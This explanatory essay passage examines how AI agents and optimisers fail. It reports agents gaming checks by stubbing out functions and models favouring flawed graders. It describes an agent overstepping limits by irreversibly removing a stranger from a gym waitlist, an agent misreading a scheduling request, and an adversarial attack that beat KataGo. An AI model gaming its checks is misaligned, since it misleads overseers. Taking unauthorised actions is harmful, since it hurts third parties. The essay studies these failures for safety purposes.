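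Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers to most questions from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks covered science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In all of them, errors were more scattered when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers split the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had more scattered errors but about the same accuracy.

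Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were equally or more scattered, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size of the networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a steady path there.

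Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that almost none of the ways a system could move from one state to the next optimise a fixed measure, so a model won't become an optimiser without considerable effort. This is a fair point about a model that has only learned to predict text, but it is less reassuring for models that companies train at great expense to score well.

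The measure is also only a rough guide to an agent's goals. If a repair is beyond the model's ability, the agent will fail every time, and its failures will count entirely as bias even though it was only ever trying to make the repair. An agent that always tried to cheat but only sometimes succeeded would produce scattered results.

The study's tasks had clear right answers, so there was little gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues expect that where such a gap exists, it will account for most of the error as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. Højmark and colleagues created a gap between what the grader rewarded and what the developer wanted, and found consistent behaviour in the late checkpoint. The two results are compatible, because models can be erratic on long tasks when the measure is sound and still reliably favour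 the score when it is flawed.

Together, the experiments strongly support the view that agents pursue goals within a task, though with lapses. They don't establish that today's models have one stable objective across tasks. Reward-seeking is the best candidate for such an objective, because it could transfer to any task where a model expects to be graded, but nobody has shown that it governs a model's behaviour in all tasks.

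### How narrow optimisers fail

A narrow optimiser can exploit a flaw in its measure. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there to hit them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

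A system can fail even when its objective is exactly what its designers want, as winning is in Go. Researchers beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by training a second program solely to find its weaknesses. The second program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo still rated it as safe. Such positions had presumably been rare in the games KataGo learned from. A strong amateur who had studied the trick later won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. Training KataGo on examples of the attack helped, but new versions of the attack still worked.

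A narrow system can also learn the wrong objective from a correct reward. Højmark and colleagues describe a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through each level instead. The mistake is invisible as long as running right leads to the coin.

In all these cases, the failure stayed inside the game. The boat could go round in circles but couldn't alter the scoreboard on another player's computer. A program that may order only between 50 and 150 sandwiches can also do only limited harm, since its worst choice, 150, still earns the shop an average of 20 a day at the original prices.

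### How agents fail

Agents can game a specification too. During the Bun rewrite, agents made code compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. But much of what agents are supposed to do has no exact measure, so they can also fail by misreading what somebody wants. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) describe an agent asked to arrange a meeting with a particular person. That person is busy, so the agent books someone else instead of trying another day. A conventional scheduling program would report that no time was available. Dignum and Dignum think a bad result can be worse than none, because other systems may act on it before anyone notices. They suggest building the main structure from traditional software with explicit goals and using a language model only for specific parts.

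Sub-tasks can also lead to errors. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift in which a temporary sub-goal comes to dominate the whole task. In a team of agents, one assigned to check answers and let nothing doubtful through may keep rejecting good ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 agent runs and found that, as tasks got longer, the main problems became errors in planning sub-tasks and forgetting earlier information. An early planning mistake often affected everything that followed.

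An agent may also understand the goal and reach it by means that nobody considered. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an August 2026 report by the Australian broadcaster ABC about Andrew Bird, a Melbourne man who had asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to book gym classes. The agent soon found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. When Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had removed another customer from the list as a test, and that the gym's booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations".

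The stranger had been first in line, so the removal would have moved Bird up by only one place. The agent could not reverse the removal. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. Bird's own description, in OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*, was milder: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful."

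The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, linked the case to specification gaming. ASD (2026) also listed ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and security flaws among the factors that make such actions more likely. All three seem to have contributed. Bird had asked what was possible, and the agent found out by doing it. The gym's system should have refused the request, whoever sent it. But the comparison with the boat race is limited, because nobody had given the agent a faulty score to maximise. Bird had a goal and many unspoken limits on how to reach it, including leaving other customers alone.

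An ordinary booking program would have had no command for cancelling a stranger's place. OpenClaw could find one because it was able to examine the booking system and write its own requests. The same freedom let the sandwich shop agent find a cheaper wholesaler.

In September 2026, Anthropic similarly concluded that its Claude models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly in several incidents during tests, but had shown no sign of goals beyond those tasks.

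### Better models and wider access

Better models have reduced some of these failures. In the investment simulation, the newer models ignored more than seven simulated years of the contrary messages that had led GPT-4o mini astray. Written reasoning often helped too, probably because it lets a model compare the record with its instructions before continuing the pattern. Failures of planning and memory may last longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* concludes that more capable models alone are unlikely to remove them, and recommends checking and repairing plans during the work.

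Cheating for a higher score is harder to predict. A better model can more accurately infer what its user wants, but also what a grader checks. Further reinforcement learning made the o3 checkpoints more likely to follow the grader, and Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies expand this kind of training. Safety training may offset some of the effect, but it would be hard to tell whether a model had improved or had only learned which behaviour the safety graders reward.

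An agent's access affects how much harm its mistakes do, even if the model stays the same. Suppose one action in 100,000 is something the owner would have forbidden. An agent that takes 200 actions a day will take a forbidden one about once every 500 days, and a company with 100 such agents can expect one about every five days. With a model that makes these mistakes a tenth as often, the company can expect one about every 50 days. If the company then connects its agents to payments and customer accounts, each mistake may do far more harm.

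Scattered errors are also harder to correct once an agent acts outside a test. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to their number, so averaging 32 answers left about a thirty-second of the variance of one. An agent can draft an email to a supplier several times and compare the drafts, but it can't send all of them and keep the best result. ASD accordingly advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a person review what they do, especially when it could affect other people.
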